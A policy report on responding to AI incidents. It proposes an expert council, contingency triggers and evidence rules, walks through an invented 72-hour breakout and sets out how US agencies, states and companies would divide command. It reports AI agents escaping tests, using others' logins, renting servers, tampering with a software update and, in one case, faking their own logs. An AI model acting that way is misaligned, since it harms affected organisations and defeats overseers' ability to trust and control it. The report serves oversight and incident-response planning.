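In early December 2026, no government appeared to have a standing council of experts for judging AI incidents, or at least none had announced one. The EU's scientific panel can send an alert but has no deadline for meeting in an emergency. Britain could convene SAGE, but it would have to choose the experts during the incident.

The newest American bodies have jobs other than rapid assessment. The Super Intelligence Force has a committee on reporting and response mechanisms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*, and the president's science advisers will study AI risks with help from Nobel laureates. The study may show officials what to prepare for, but its experts are not on call. In July the White House announced a group for AI developers and providers of essential services to share information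 about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September for a five-member board to investigate major incidents, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, but investigators mostly start work after the emergency.

### A national centre, a working group and plans made in advance

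The most detailed American proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo by a fellow of one of the organisation's policy programmes. The memo would expand CAISSI, then still called CAISI, into a "CAISI+" within the Department of Commerce. By law, its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates security policy in the White House. In an emergency the director could:

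- put an assessment into the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president;
- convene an emergency session of the NSC's Deputies Committee (the second-ranking officials of the main departments) or its Principals Committee (cabinet members);
- contact the national security adviser directly;
- issue a "Critical AI Threat Warning" through the kind of channel that carries warnings about terrorism.

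The power to convene is probably the most valuable of these. A technical agency's warning normally goes up through its department, and any office on the way can decide it is not urgent. Under the memo's plan, the person who understands the danger could call the decision-makers together that evening.

CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with CAISI's budget of about $10 million in mid-2025. Much of the money would pay for 80 to 150 technical staff and for computers secure enough to hold frontier models. A council alone would be far cheaper. It takes about five full-time staff to keep one duty officer available for all 168 hours of the week. If each costs $200,000 a year, and 30 outside experts each receive a $20,000 retainer, the total is $1.6 million. This rough estimate suggests that a small country could afford a council even if it had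 to rely on tests run by others.

The memo's plan also makes the director of CAISI+ judge the centre's own work. If the centre had tested a model in March and found nothing alarming, the director might have to tell the president in July that the tests had missed something. Outside experts would find that easier to say, but the memo gives them no role in emergency assessments. It does propose that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, study the centre's technical rigour as part of a review after three years.

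*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on coordination between agencies. It recommends making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks and creating a working group on AI and national security, led jointly by the NSC and the White House science office. It also recommends exercises with companies and non-profits, and contingency plans for AI scenarios so that the government can act faster. One of these plans would set out how to make information sharing and dangerous-capability tests compulsory if voluntary arrangements prove inadequate.

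Events since then suggest they have. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded, and TechRadar says Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. But nobody had defined "inadequate", so neither delay automatically triggered anything.

### The case for "if this, then that"

A contingency plan works better when it names both the condition and the response, because officials can then act without first meeting to decide whether to act. Planning ahead also has a political benefit. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which relays Axios, AI companies expect no new regulation under current conditions but want to influence what US leaders consider after a catastrophe. Companies are entitled to plan for that, but a government with no plans of its own will then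 have to negotiate with well-prepared companies while the public is frightened.

People who worry about too much government power have reached a similar conclusion. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that several US states limited their governors' emergency powers only after governors had used them in the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2021, for instance, Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato wants the rules for an AI emergency settled before anyone is tempted to abuse emergency powers.

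The main objection is that plans cover only what somebody foresaw. Few planners in 2025 would have written down what to do if an agent filed visa applications. A fixed response can also be wrong for the case at hand. "If an agent escapes, shut down every machine it has used" sounds prudent, but it could destroy the evidence that would lead responders to its other copies. So it makes sense to fix only the first steps in advance, and only those that are cheap and easy to reverse. These examples are illustrative:

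| If | Then, without further discussion |
|---|---|
| A developer cannot confirm that it has stopped every copy of an agent | The council's duty members meet within two hours |
| An agent has used another organisation's login | That organisation hears within an hour, even if the facts are incomplete |
| Two developers report the same dangerous behaviour within six months | All frontier developers receive a description and check their own logs |
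| A developer has not handed over the agreed records after 12 hours | Officials start the legal steps to compel it |

### Why the evidence is hard to read

The best account of the problems a council would face comes from a workshop NIST held in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. The report, announced on 2 November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers both attacks on AI systems and harm the systems cause.

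Some of the records a council needs may never have been made. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised action. A log might show that an agent with permission to send email did so at 2.05 p.m., but not whether its user had asked it to. Participants recommended recording what happens between an agent's actions, which they called "reasoning-layer telemetry". But MeriTalk reports that they also saw a conflict between keeping prompts, outputs and tool records for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. The records of a hospital's agent, for example, would contain patients' details.

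SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six kinds of record that responders need in order to reconstruct what an agent did. The table adds what a council would use each one for, and a guess at who would hold it if the agent had escaped from a developer's test.

| Record | What the council can learn from it | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and context | Whether anyone told the agent to do this | Developer |
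| List of tools and capabilities | What else it could have done | Developer |
| Log of actions and decisions | What it did, and in what order | Developer |
| Authority and delegation | Whose permissions it used | Developer, login provider and victims |
| Outputs and where they went | Who else is affected | Victims and cloud companies |
| Snapshot of the configuration | How to recreate the event | Developer or a testing contractor |

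Workshop participants noted that model providers, resellers, cloud companies and other vendors may each control part of the evidence. TechRadar reports that some Anthropic tests reached the live internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A council investigating them would have needed that partner's records too. TechRadar's contributor, from the security firm Mitiga, also advises checking an agent's account of its actions against the logs of the systems it reached. That seems right, given that OpenAI's agents faked some of their own logs.

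Even with complete records, a council may be unable to reproduce an incident, because AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions. If an agent breaks out in 2% of its runs, the chance that engineers see no breakout in 20 runs is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. They would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Twenty runs without a breakout would be weak evidence that the agent is safe, although a company could truthfully announce that it had been unable to reproduce the problem.

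### Who calls the meeting

Convening the council automatically would avoid the kind of delay WHO had in January 2020, but members may stop responding after too many false alarms.

A rough count suggests that a rapid assessment council might be called nearly once a week. A TechRadar contributor counted some 15 cases that reached an outside party among those developers disclosed between July and October. The contributor thinks the true total of cases is probably over 80, and if half of those reached outsiders, the council might be called more than twice a week. Many of the disclosed cases were months old when they came out, so the rate of new incidents could be lower.

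Two calls a week is too many for a full council but manageable for three people on duty. With 30 experts on the roster, each would be on duty for about five weeks a year. The three could meet automatically whenever an agent gets into an outside system or a developer cannot confirm that it has stopped every copy. The full council would meet at level 3 on the severity scale, or earlier if any of the three asked.

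Officials should still be able to convene the council for an event that no trigger covers, but they should not be able to cancel an automatic meeting, since they would most want to do so when an incident is awkward. Members also need the right to meet in response to a victim's report or a news story. Otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by calling a break-in a "vulnerability", as OpenAI did in its first email to Australia.

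### Who sits on the council

A developer's engineers understand its models and logs better than anyone else, but they also have a stake in protecting their employer and often own shares in it. Engineers from a rival company would have similar skills, but they would see a competitor's secrets and might benefit from damage to its reputation.

The council could hear the developer's engineers as witnesses, who would answer questions and leave the call before the council discusses its grade. Staff of other AI companies could answer technical questions in the same way. Former employees could be full members if they declared any shares they still held and stayed out of cases that affected them.

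There are enough independent people to fill a roster, though few of them have trained a frontier model. Of the 13 speakers on the programme for NIST's May workshop, three came from Google, Amazon's cloud business and the Frontier Model Forum, and two came from security firms. The other eight worked for universities, non-profits or government bodies.

A council also needs experts from outside computing. It would need a chemist, for example, to judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a nerve agent.

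### Security clearance

Some of the evidence will be secret. A break-in by an AI agent might resemble the work of a foreign intelligence service, or reveal how to damage a power grid, and officials will not discuss either with people who lack a clearance. In the United States a top secret clearance can take more than six months, so council members would have to apply long before an emergency.

Requiring every member to hold a security clearance would exclude most foreign researchers, who make up a large share of the field. Cleared members would also find it harder to explain their advice in public. A reasonable compromise is to clear about a third of the roster, who would review the secret material and tell the others what it implies for the decision. That group should be larger than the three members of the EU panel who may see a provider's documents, so that there is room for disagreement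 among its members.

Members need some vetting even if nothing is classified, because a council would collect the secrets of several companies. Asianet Newsable reports that the FBI has charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The criminal complaint says the company used the room to discuss research, product plans and government work.

### Access to logs and models

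In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA and CISA ask developers to collect and keep evidence. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, this includes model weights and test environments, as far as an investigation needs them. The practices are voluntary, and keeping evidence does not in itself give anyone else access to it.

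Voluntary access has the advantage of speed, since a cooperative company can put an engineer on the phone in ten minutes. The Federation of American Scientists suggests writing protocols for emergency access to models, building on CAISI's existing voluntary agreements. It also wants the White House to examine whether existing laws are enough. One option would be a power to subpoena evidence, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents.

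A subpoena would help investigators but would probably be too slow for a council, because a company can contest one for weeks. A council would do better with a duty that exists before the incident, such as a law requiring developers to hand over the six kinds of record within 12 hours. Until legislators pass one, governments could set terms as customers. Workshop participants discussed writing audit rights, notification clauses and commitments on evidence into contracts. The contracts would have to mention internal research models, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, because a clause about the product a government buys would not cover them.

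Access to the model itself is harder. The memo cites an estimate that a cluster of only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. But the cluster would be difficult to protect from foreign governments, and anyone who broke in could steal the model's weights. In the first 72 hours, a council could avoid this problem by having the developer run the tests on its own machines, while an engineer working for the council chose and observed them. This would make it harder, though not impossible, for a dishonest company to rig the results.

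### Disagreement and confidence

In October 2002 a US intelligence estimate judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate recorded its reasons. The public version reduced that dissent to the words "most analysts". The bureau turned out to be right, but readers of the public version had no way of knowing how strong its case was.

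Recording dissent can let leaders choose whichever opinion they like, which is the usual argument against it. It can also make members more careful about what they say, since their names might leak. A council can limit both problems by allowing each dissenter one paragraph, unnamed in the published version, that must say what evidence would settle the matter. The evidence requirement is the most useful part in an emergency, because responders then know which log to look for next.

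Words such as "possible" and "likely" can mean different odds to different people. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had worked on it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now give such words fixed ranges, with "likely" meaning 55–80%.

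A council can give a wide range, and say separately how good the evidence is, even if experts object that they can't put a number on something that has never happened. "About 15%, based on one log that we have not checked" is much more useful to a minister than "cannot be ruled out".

### Advice or decision

If the council could order a company to switch off a model, it would save the time that officials spend reading its advice. But switching off a model may harm people too, for example if hospitals rely on it, and AI experts have no special authority to weigh one group's safety against another's. Companies would also have more reason to lobby over who sits on the council.

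If the council can only advise, officials can ignore it without saying so. A middle course is to require officials to answer in writing within six hours, either accepting the advice or giving reasons for rejecting it. The council could also have one power of its own, to order that nobody delete anything. Such an order imposes little burden and is easy to reverse if it is a mistake.

The council's findings might matter most when officials consider using emergency powers. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an industry blog post from Bureau of AI, describes three proposals from California and Congress in November 2026 that would allow emergency shutdowns. None is law, and the post points out that all three assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe. The Cato Institute argues that a lab's internal warning should not justify emergency powers without independent scrutiny,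 which a council could provide. But if the law required a finding from the council first, a slow or divided council could block an urgent response. It would be safer to let officials act at once for a short fixed period, perhaps three days, and require a finding only if they wanted to continue.

### Seventy-two hours

In this invented breakout, a developer is testing a coding agent in a closed environment. At 6 a.m. on a Saturday, an engineer notices that the agent has logged in to the systems of a company that makes payroll software for 40 clients. She stops the test, but the payroll company still sees activity on the account. Hour 0 is 9 a.m., when the developer phones the government. The grades are action grades on the illustrative five-level scale.

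| Hour | What people know | Main question | Grade | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent used a payroll company's login, and something is still active | Is a copy still running? | 2 | None yet; the duty members meet automatically |
| 2 | The login might allow changes to the software update due at noon | Has the agent changed it? (about 15% likely) | 2 | Cancel the login and hold the update |
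| 6 | The activity comes from two servers that the agent rented from a cloud company | Is the model itself running there? | 4 | Disconnect the servers but leave them switched on, and copy their contents |
| 12 | The servers held only a small program that sent requests to the model on the developer's own machines | Did the model's weights get out? (85% confident they did not, one dissent) | 4 | Find the records of the developer's second internet connection |
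| 24 | The weights almost certainly stayed put, but six clients had installed an altered test version of the update, and one is an electricity company | Could the agent have reached the power grid? | 3 | Warn all 40 clients and isolate the payroll computers of the six |
| 48 | The electricity company's engineers rule out wider access, and 100 repeats of the test produce no breakout | Can the developer restart the test? | 2 | Not until it has closed the route the agent used |
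| 72 | The agent affected eight outside organisations, at a cost of about $4 million | Who takes over? | 2 | Stand down and hand the records to investigators |

The grade at hour 0 is too low to convene the full council. The three duty members meet only because the developer cannot confirm that it has stopped every copy. If the council had waited for level 3, it would have first met at hour 6, three hours after the update was due to go out to all 40 clients.

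At hour 2 the duty members think it unlikely that the agent has changed the update, but they advise holding it anyway. The delay will cost the payroll company about $300,000. If the agent has changed the update, cleaning up could cost $20 million. At a 15% chance, the expected cost is $3 million, ten times the cost of waiting. A council that reported only its best guess would have said that the update was probably fine.

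The grade rises to 4 at hour 6 because copies seem to be running where the developer cannot reach them. By hour 12 this looks less likely. The weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes, or 250 if compressed to a quarter of their size, and the developer's network equipment recorded only 40 gigabytes leaving the building. One member dissents because those records cover only one of the developer's two internet connections. She says the other connection's records would settle the question. The chair keeps the grade at 4 until those records arrive at hour 20 and show another 3 gigabytes.

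Officials may find this frustrating, because the council kept them on high alert for eight hours over something most members considered unlikely. But no one could recall a stolen model, and waiting mainly deprived officials of sleep.

The developer wants to restart its test at hour 48, and its draft press statement says that engineers "could not reproduce" the breakout in 100 attempts. An agent that breaks out in 2% of runs would get through 100 runs without a breakout about 13% of the time, so the council asks the company to remove the sentence. The council also wants to know how the agent got out, because the answer does not depend on luck in the reruns.

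The council could not stop the six clients from installing the test version, because they did so on Friday night, before anyone knew about the agent. Holding the update kept it from the other 34 clients.

### How a council goes wrong

A council can fail by rarely meeting. The people who grade incidents may not want to wake 10 experts on a Sunday, so they will be tempted to grade an incident 2 when it could be a 2 or a 3. If officials grade 15 of a year's 40 reports just below the threshold and none just above it, someone independent should regrade a sample.

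The council may also meet regularly but rely too heavily on the developer's account of the incident. Early signs are that its reports cite the company's presentations and summaries more often than logs, or that a request for a record goes unanswered for a second day. Staff can track how many of the council's main findings rest on at least one record from outside the developer.

Some AI agents will act too fast for a council to help. In July, OpenAI's responders took more than five hours to begin stopping an attack on the company's own systems. Three experts on the phone within two hours might have shortened the delay, but an automatic shutdown would have been better. If a council keeps recommending steps that a company took hours earlier, its members should spend more time deciding which shutdowns to automate and less on live incidents.

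Stated probabilities make it possible to check a council's judgement over time. Of 20 statements it makes with 80% confidence, about 16 should prove true. If only 10 do, the council is overconfident. If all 20 do, it is probably too cautious, because a well-calibrated group would get all 20 right only about 1% of the time, assuming the statements are independent. A run of unanimous reports is also suspicious, especially on days when the evidence was poor.

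Political pressure tends to appear first in the questions put to the council. A minister who wants to reassure the public may ask "Is there any evidence of danger to the power supply?" when the useful question is how confident the experts are that the supply is safe. At hour 12 of the invented breakout, the honest answer to the minister's question would have been no, although the agent had already reached an electricity company's payroll computers. The council should publish both the question it was asked and the question it thinks it should have been asked.

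## Dividing command between federal agencies, states and companies

A council can judge how serious an AI incident is, but somebody else has to send engineers, warn the public and deal with the developer. Suppose a San Francisco company is testing an agent on servers in Virginia, and the agent changes the pump settings of a water company in Ohio. The FBI, CISA, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), three governors and the developer would each have a role in the response. No public federal plan puts any of them in charge of AI incidents specifically.

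The nearest equivalent is a directive on cyber incidents that President Obama issued on 26 July 2016.

### The cyber model

The White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (PPD-41, 2016) divides the federal response to any cyber incident into three concurrent lines of effort. In a significant incident (level 3 or above on the cyber severity scale), each line has a lead agency.

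| Line of effort | Lead agency | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Collect evidence, identify the attacker, find other victims, disrupt the attack |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA | Help victims to protect and repair their systems, and warn others with the same weakness |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combine what the agencies know about the threat and find the gaps |

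According to Government Technology magazine, federal officials compared a cyber incident to an arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the detectives.

A federal agency that is itself a victim has a fourth job, keeping its services running and answering to Congress and the press. Private victims normally handle this themselves.

Two groups coordinate the agencies. The Cyber Response Group, made up of senior officials from the main departments, works on policy in the White House and sends hard choices up to the National Security Council's committees. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group handles the response to one particular incident. Officials form one when:

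- the Cyber Response Group or a National Security Council committee orders it;
- two or more agencies that normally take part in the Cyber Response Group ask for it;
- a significant incident affects an operator whose failure could cause a regional or national catastrophe. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides in advance which operators these are.

The group includes the three lead agencies and the department responsible for the affected industry. Under the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), that is the EPA for water and the health department for hospitals. States and companies can also join. The group dissolves when one agency can handle the remaining work.

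Each agency in a Unified Coordination Group keeps control of its own people and equipment, and the group cannot give them orders. If the FBI wanted the Virginia servers left running to gather evidence and CISA wanted them off, the group could only try to broker an agreement or send the dispute to the White House. Giving the group power to overrule agencies would have run into legal trouble, because Congress gave the FBI its investigative powers and a presidential directive can't transfer them to a committee.

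### SolarWinds

In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, which sells software for managing computer networks. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The security firm FireEye found the code while investigating a theft of its own tools and made it public on 13 December, roughly nine months after the first infected updates went out.

Three days later the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced a Unified Coordination Group. By 5 January 2021 the group had reported that fewer than ten federal agencies had suffered further intrusions. In March the White House formed another group after attacks on Microsoft's email servers and invited private companies to take part for the first time. It wound down both groups in April.

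The Government Accountability Office reviewed the two responses in 2022. Agencies told it that one central forum had helped, but that sharing information was often slow and difficult. They had also kept logs to very different standards, which limited the evidence. The three-day delay was short for so many agencies and did little harm in a case that had already lasted nine months, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents needed only about three days to attack Hugging Face's servers from start to finish.

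### A plan from 2016

PPD-41 also ordered a national cyber incident response plan, which the Department of Homeland Security finished at the end of 2016. The plan explains in more detail how the lead agencies, states and companies should work together. A draft update from December 2024 added a clearer sequence of decisions for detection and response, and more on companies' role. CISA does not appear to have published a final version, so the 2016 plan remains in effect.

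Some of the offices in the plan have since changed. Congress created CISA in 2018, and it took over the Homeland Security centre that had led asset response. That same year, the White House abolished the post of cybersecurity coordinator, whose holder chaired the Cyber Response Group. In 2021 Congress created a national cyber director, who is legally required to lead planning for the federal response to major cyberattacks. CISA lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025. An official using the old plan in an emergency would first have to find out who now does each job and whether they still have enough staff.

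### When there is no attacker

Parts of PPD-41 suit AI agents well. It defines a cyber incident as any event on a computer network that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" systems or information, so an incident requires neither a human attacker nor completed damage. Officials consider related incidents together when they decide whether harm is significant, which settles much of the argument over whether 20 visa forms are one event or 20. Two agencies can start a coordination group without waiting for the White House, so in the Ohio case CISA and the EPA could do it with a phone call.

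Threat response is a worse fit. The FBI leads it because a foreign state may be behind a serious attack. If the agent acted on its own, the only people the FBI could investigate would be the developer's employees, whose help the other responders need. An engineer who fears a criminal charge will call a lawyer before explaining how the agent gets its passwords. The FBI could assign one team to stop the agent and another to consider charges later, but the engineers would want to know whether the second team could read the first team's notes.

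The rules on notifying victims could also work badly when a company's own AI causes the incident. Under PPD-41, federal responders "generally will defer to affected entities" about telling other affected companies and the public, which is considerate towards a company that has been hacked. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems as well as other people's, so OpenAI was an affected entity too. Read literally, the directive would have had the government defer to OpenAI on whether to tell anyone else. An AI version of the directive would need an exception for the company whose system caused the incident.

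The directive does not assign anyone to understand the AI system. Intelligence support is supposed to tell responders about an adversary. For an AI agent, they would need to know what it can do, how many copies exist and what would stop it. CAISI seems the obvious agency to lead a "model response" line of effort to do this, but its published role is testing and standards. It would need duty officers, and developers would have to agree in advance to give it access.

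Someone must also decide when a system can restart. In July, OpenAI restarted its tests on its own authority two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. The White House annex has a useful rule for federal computers. If an incident affects several agencies or a public service, the agency that owns the system decides when to restart it, but the lead agencies must first give it a joint written recommendation. A similar rule for developers would leave the decision with the company, but the company would find it hard to explain later why it had ignored a written warning.

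The directive does not cover a chatbot that gives someone working instructions for a nerve agent, because no computer is in danger. Under other plans, the FBI would investigate the plot as a weapons case and health agencies would prepare for casualties. None of those plans makes anyone responsible for asking the developer who else received the instructions.

### CISA's playbook and Executive Order 14409

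CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, explains how to get information about AI-related incidents and weaknesses to the right people. It has checklists of what a company should send and markings that limit who may see it, and it describes how CISA checks the information and passes it on. About 150 specialists from government, industry and abroad contributed, and CISA tested the ideas in two exercises in 2024. The playbook deals mainly with attacks on AI systems. Taking part is voluntary, and the playbook gives CISA no new power.

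Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives work on AI and cybersecurity to a different set of agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work as follows:

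- **The Treasury** forms a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find software weaknesses and coordinate the fixes.
- **The NSA's director** decides which models have strong enough hacking skills to count as "covered frontier models", using a secret set of tests.
- **The Treasury, the NSA and CISA** design a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.
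- **The Attorney General** gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order does not name a lead agency for an AI incident, and it complicates the existing division of duties. Homeland Security is responsible for asset response, which includes warning others about a weakness, but the Treasury now runs the clearinghouse for weaknesses. In July, OpenAI's agents got into a server through a flaw in JFrog's software. If OpenAI had told the government, either department could have claimed the job of warning JFrog's other customers or assumed that the other was doing it.

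The access scheme also concerns models that a company plans to release. A developer may ask for a ruling on a model still in development, but it has little reason to ask about one it will keep in-house, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The order rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence, so officials have no licence to revoke if a developer refuses to cooperate.

### The Super Intelligence Force

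The Super Intelligence Force looks more like a central command than anything else in Washington, but its job is to advise. Jay Clayton chairs it, and the vice chairs are Federal Trade Commission head Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

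The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. Stan reports that this started the 120-day period, which would put the deadline at 12 February 2027 instead of 1 February. The report to the president will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the costs of too much regulation. The Force will also examine how the government could respond better with its existing powers, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

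That last task matters most for emergencies, because the Force and the Cyber Response Group could both claim authority over a case like Hugging Face. The Cyber Response Group answers to the National Security Council, while the Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so a dispute over whether to publish a developer's name could go up two separate chains of command. The president could settle it, but he shouldn't have to during an incident. A sentence in the February report saying which group yields to the other would be enough to prevent this.

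Clayton is also director of national intelligence, so he already leads one of PPD-41's three lines of effort and has staff and access to classified information. But long-standing rules restrict what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans, and responding to the Ohio incident would mostly involve searching American companies' records. The FBI or CISA would have to do the searching.

### The Justice Department's task force

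Attorney General Todd Blanche set up the Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that he or two of his officials will chair it, with representatives from the FBI and the national security, criminal, civil and antitrust divisions, among others. Part of its job is to keep prosecutors from interfering with each other's work. If an AI agent broke into companies in six states, six US attorneys might each open a case and demand the same logs.

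When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it as they open an AI investigation and again before they bring charges or settle. According to National Law Review, this is likely to slow investigations. The memorandum lets prosecutors skip the notice in urgent cases, such as an imminent threat to public safety or a risk of losing evidence, so the delay should mostly affect cases that can wait.

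The task force exists to fight misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The memorandum also mentions companies that engage in unlawful conduct, which might cover a careless developer, but it doesn't directly cover an AI agent that acts without instructions.

States have a particular reason for caution because the new body absorbed an earlier task force, along with its staff and open matters. A January 2026 Department of Justice memorandum had given that task force the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. California's emergency office could end up sharing an incident report with a department that wants a court to strike down the law that required the report.

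### What governors can do

Governors have broader emergency powers than any federal AI body, though only within their own states. In March 2018, Colorado's governor declared an emergency and brought in the National Guard after ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) hit the state transport department. Minnesota's governor sent the Guard's cyber specialists to help Saint Paul after a cyberattack on the city in July 2025.

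California's Emergency Services Act lists "cyberterrorism" among the causes of a state of emergency, along with fires, floods, epidemics and "other conditions" too big for one city or county to handle. An AI incident that didn't involve terrorism could qualify as one of those other conditions. Once the governor declares an emergency, he can direct every state agency, suspend some regulations and commandeer private property, though no governor has used these powers on an AI developer.

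California's Office of Emergency Services has a cybersecurity centre that brings together the highway patrol, the technology department and the military department. SB 53 lets the office pass developers' reports to the federal government, so the office could help Ohio even if California were unharmed. But most of the office's experience is with visible disasters.

State borders are the main limit on a governor's authority. Ohio's governor could send tankers of drinking water and order state engineers to the pumps, but he has no authority over the servers in Virginia or the company in San Francisco. States can lend each other staff under a mutual aid compact that all 50 have joined. The compact was designed for hurricanes but would work equally well for lending a team that can read an AI agent's logs. It does not let a governor give orders to a company in another state.

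In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave states and local governments a larger part in preparing for emergencies, including cyberattacks. This makes sense for repairing pumps and informing residents, but it works poorly for stopping an AI agent active in ten states, because ten governors would have to make the same demand of one company.

### Whether disaster law applies

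The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, lets the president send aid to a state after a "major disaster" or an "emergency". A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause. An emergency is any situation in which the president decides a state needs federal help to save lives or property or to avert a catastrophe. If an AI agent opened the gates of a dam, the flood would count as a major disaster, but if it poisoned a city's water, that would probably be only an emergency.

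Two water crises support that reading. In January 2014 a chemical spill in West Virginia left about 300,000 people without usable tap water, and President Obama declared an emergency the next day. In 2016 Michigan's governor asked for a major disaster declaration after lead got into Flint's water. Obama refused because the cause was human, and declared an emergency instead. But a determined president has some discretion over what counts as a major disaster. In 2020 Trump declared one in every state for the Covid-19 pandemic, although it was neither a fire nor a flood.

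Aid for an event labeled an emergency is capped at $5 million unless the president decides that more is needed and reports this to Congress. For 300,000 people, that is about $17 each. A governor normally has to request the declaration. The money supports the state's response, so it would pay for bottled water in Ohio but would not give anyone authority over the developer.

In 2021, Congress also authorized the Secretary of Homeland Security to declare a significant cyber incident for up to 120 days and draw on a $100 million fund to help public and private victims. The definition of "significant" closely follows PPD-41's, so an AI agent breaking into hospital networks might qualify, but a model helping to build a weapon would not.

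### What companies tell each other

Developers have their own channel for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and capabilities of concern.

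This channel could help in a fast-moving incident because engineers at a rival company would understand a warning at once. If OpenAI had used it on 5 July to describe agents taking over a software server, Anthropic could have searched its own logs that week instead of starting after OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July. It is not public whether OpenAI sent its fellow members anything earlier.

The agreement doesn't give governments a copy, and it leaves out the organizations most likely to be victims. Hugging Face was not one of the six members, and no water company is a member. The Forum also can't direct a response, because its members compete with one another and would not accept orders from an association they fund. The government coordination group of March 2021 is a better model because companies joined it for one incident and left when the incident was over.

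### How a reactor emergency divides the work

Under US nuclear emergency plans, the plant's operator decides which emergency class applies, notifies state and local officials and recommends protective steps. The governor or local officials decide whether people should shelter, leave or take iodine tablets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) checks the operator's judgement, advises the state and can issue orders to the plant. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) judges in advance whether the plans for the surrounding area would work.

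These arrangements exist partly because of confusion at Three Mile Island. On 30 March 1979, two days into the accident, a helicopter measured a high radiation level directly above a plant chimney. NRC staff near Washington mistook the reading for one on the ground and recommended an evacuation out to ten miles. Governor Dick Thornburgh called the NRC's chairman and got different advice. He finally suggested that pregnant women and young children within five miles leave, and well over 100,000 people left.

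| Question | Reactor emergency | AI incident today |
|---|---|---|
| Who grades it? | The operator, against a list that the regulator has approved | The developer, by its own rules |
| Who protects the public? | The governor and local officials, on the operator's recommendation | Governors, if anyone tells them |
| Who checks the company? | The NRC, which has inspectors at every plant | Nobody with a clear power to do so |
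| Who decides on a restart? | The operator, with the NRC able to forbid it | The developer |

The arrangement for nuclear plants works partly because everyone knows where a reactor is. A plant can rehearse every two years with the same county officials, who know which families live downwind. An AI developer can't rehearse with every county its agent might reach, so the federal office that takes its call would have to work out which governor to contact.

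The NRC's licensing power over nuclear plants is harder to copy for AI. A plant operator that hid an emergency could lose its licence and, with it, the whole business. But this division of command doesn't depend entirely on licensing. Congress could require AI developers to grade incidents against an agreed list and recommend precautions to victims, without requiring a licence to train a model.

### China and the European Union

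China puts the party and central government at the top. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response to cyber incidents, and a national headquarters takes over the most serious ones. Local governments manage most emergencies on their own territory under the Emergency Response Law. Companies follow instructions and report upwards. This arrangement avoids disputes over who is in charge, but provincial officials may be reluctant to report bad news to the superiors who decide their careers.

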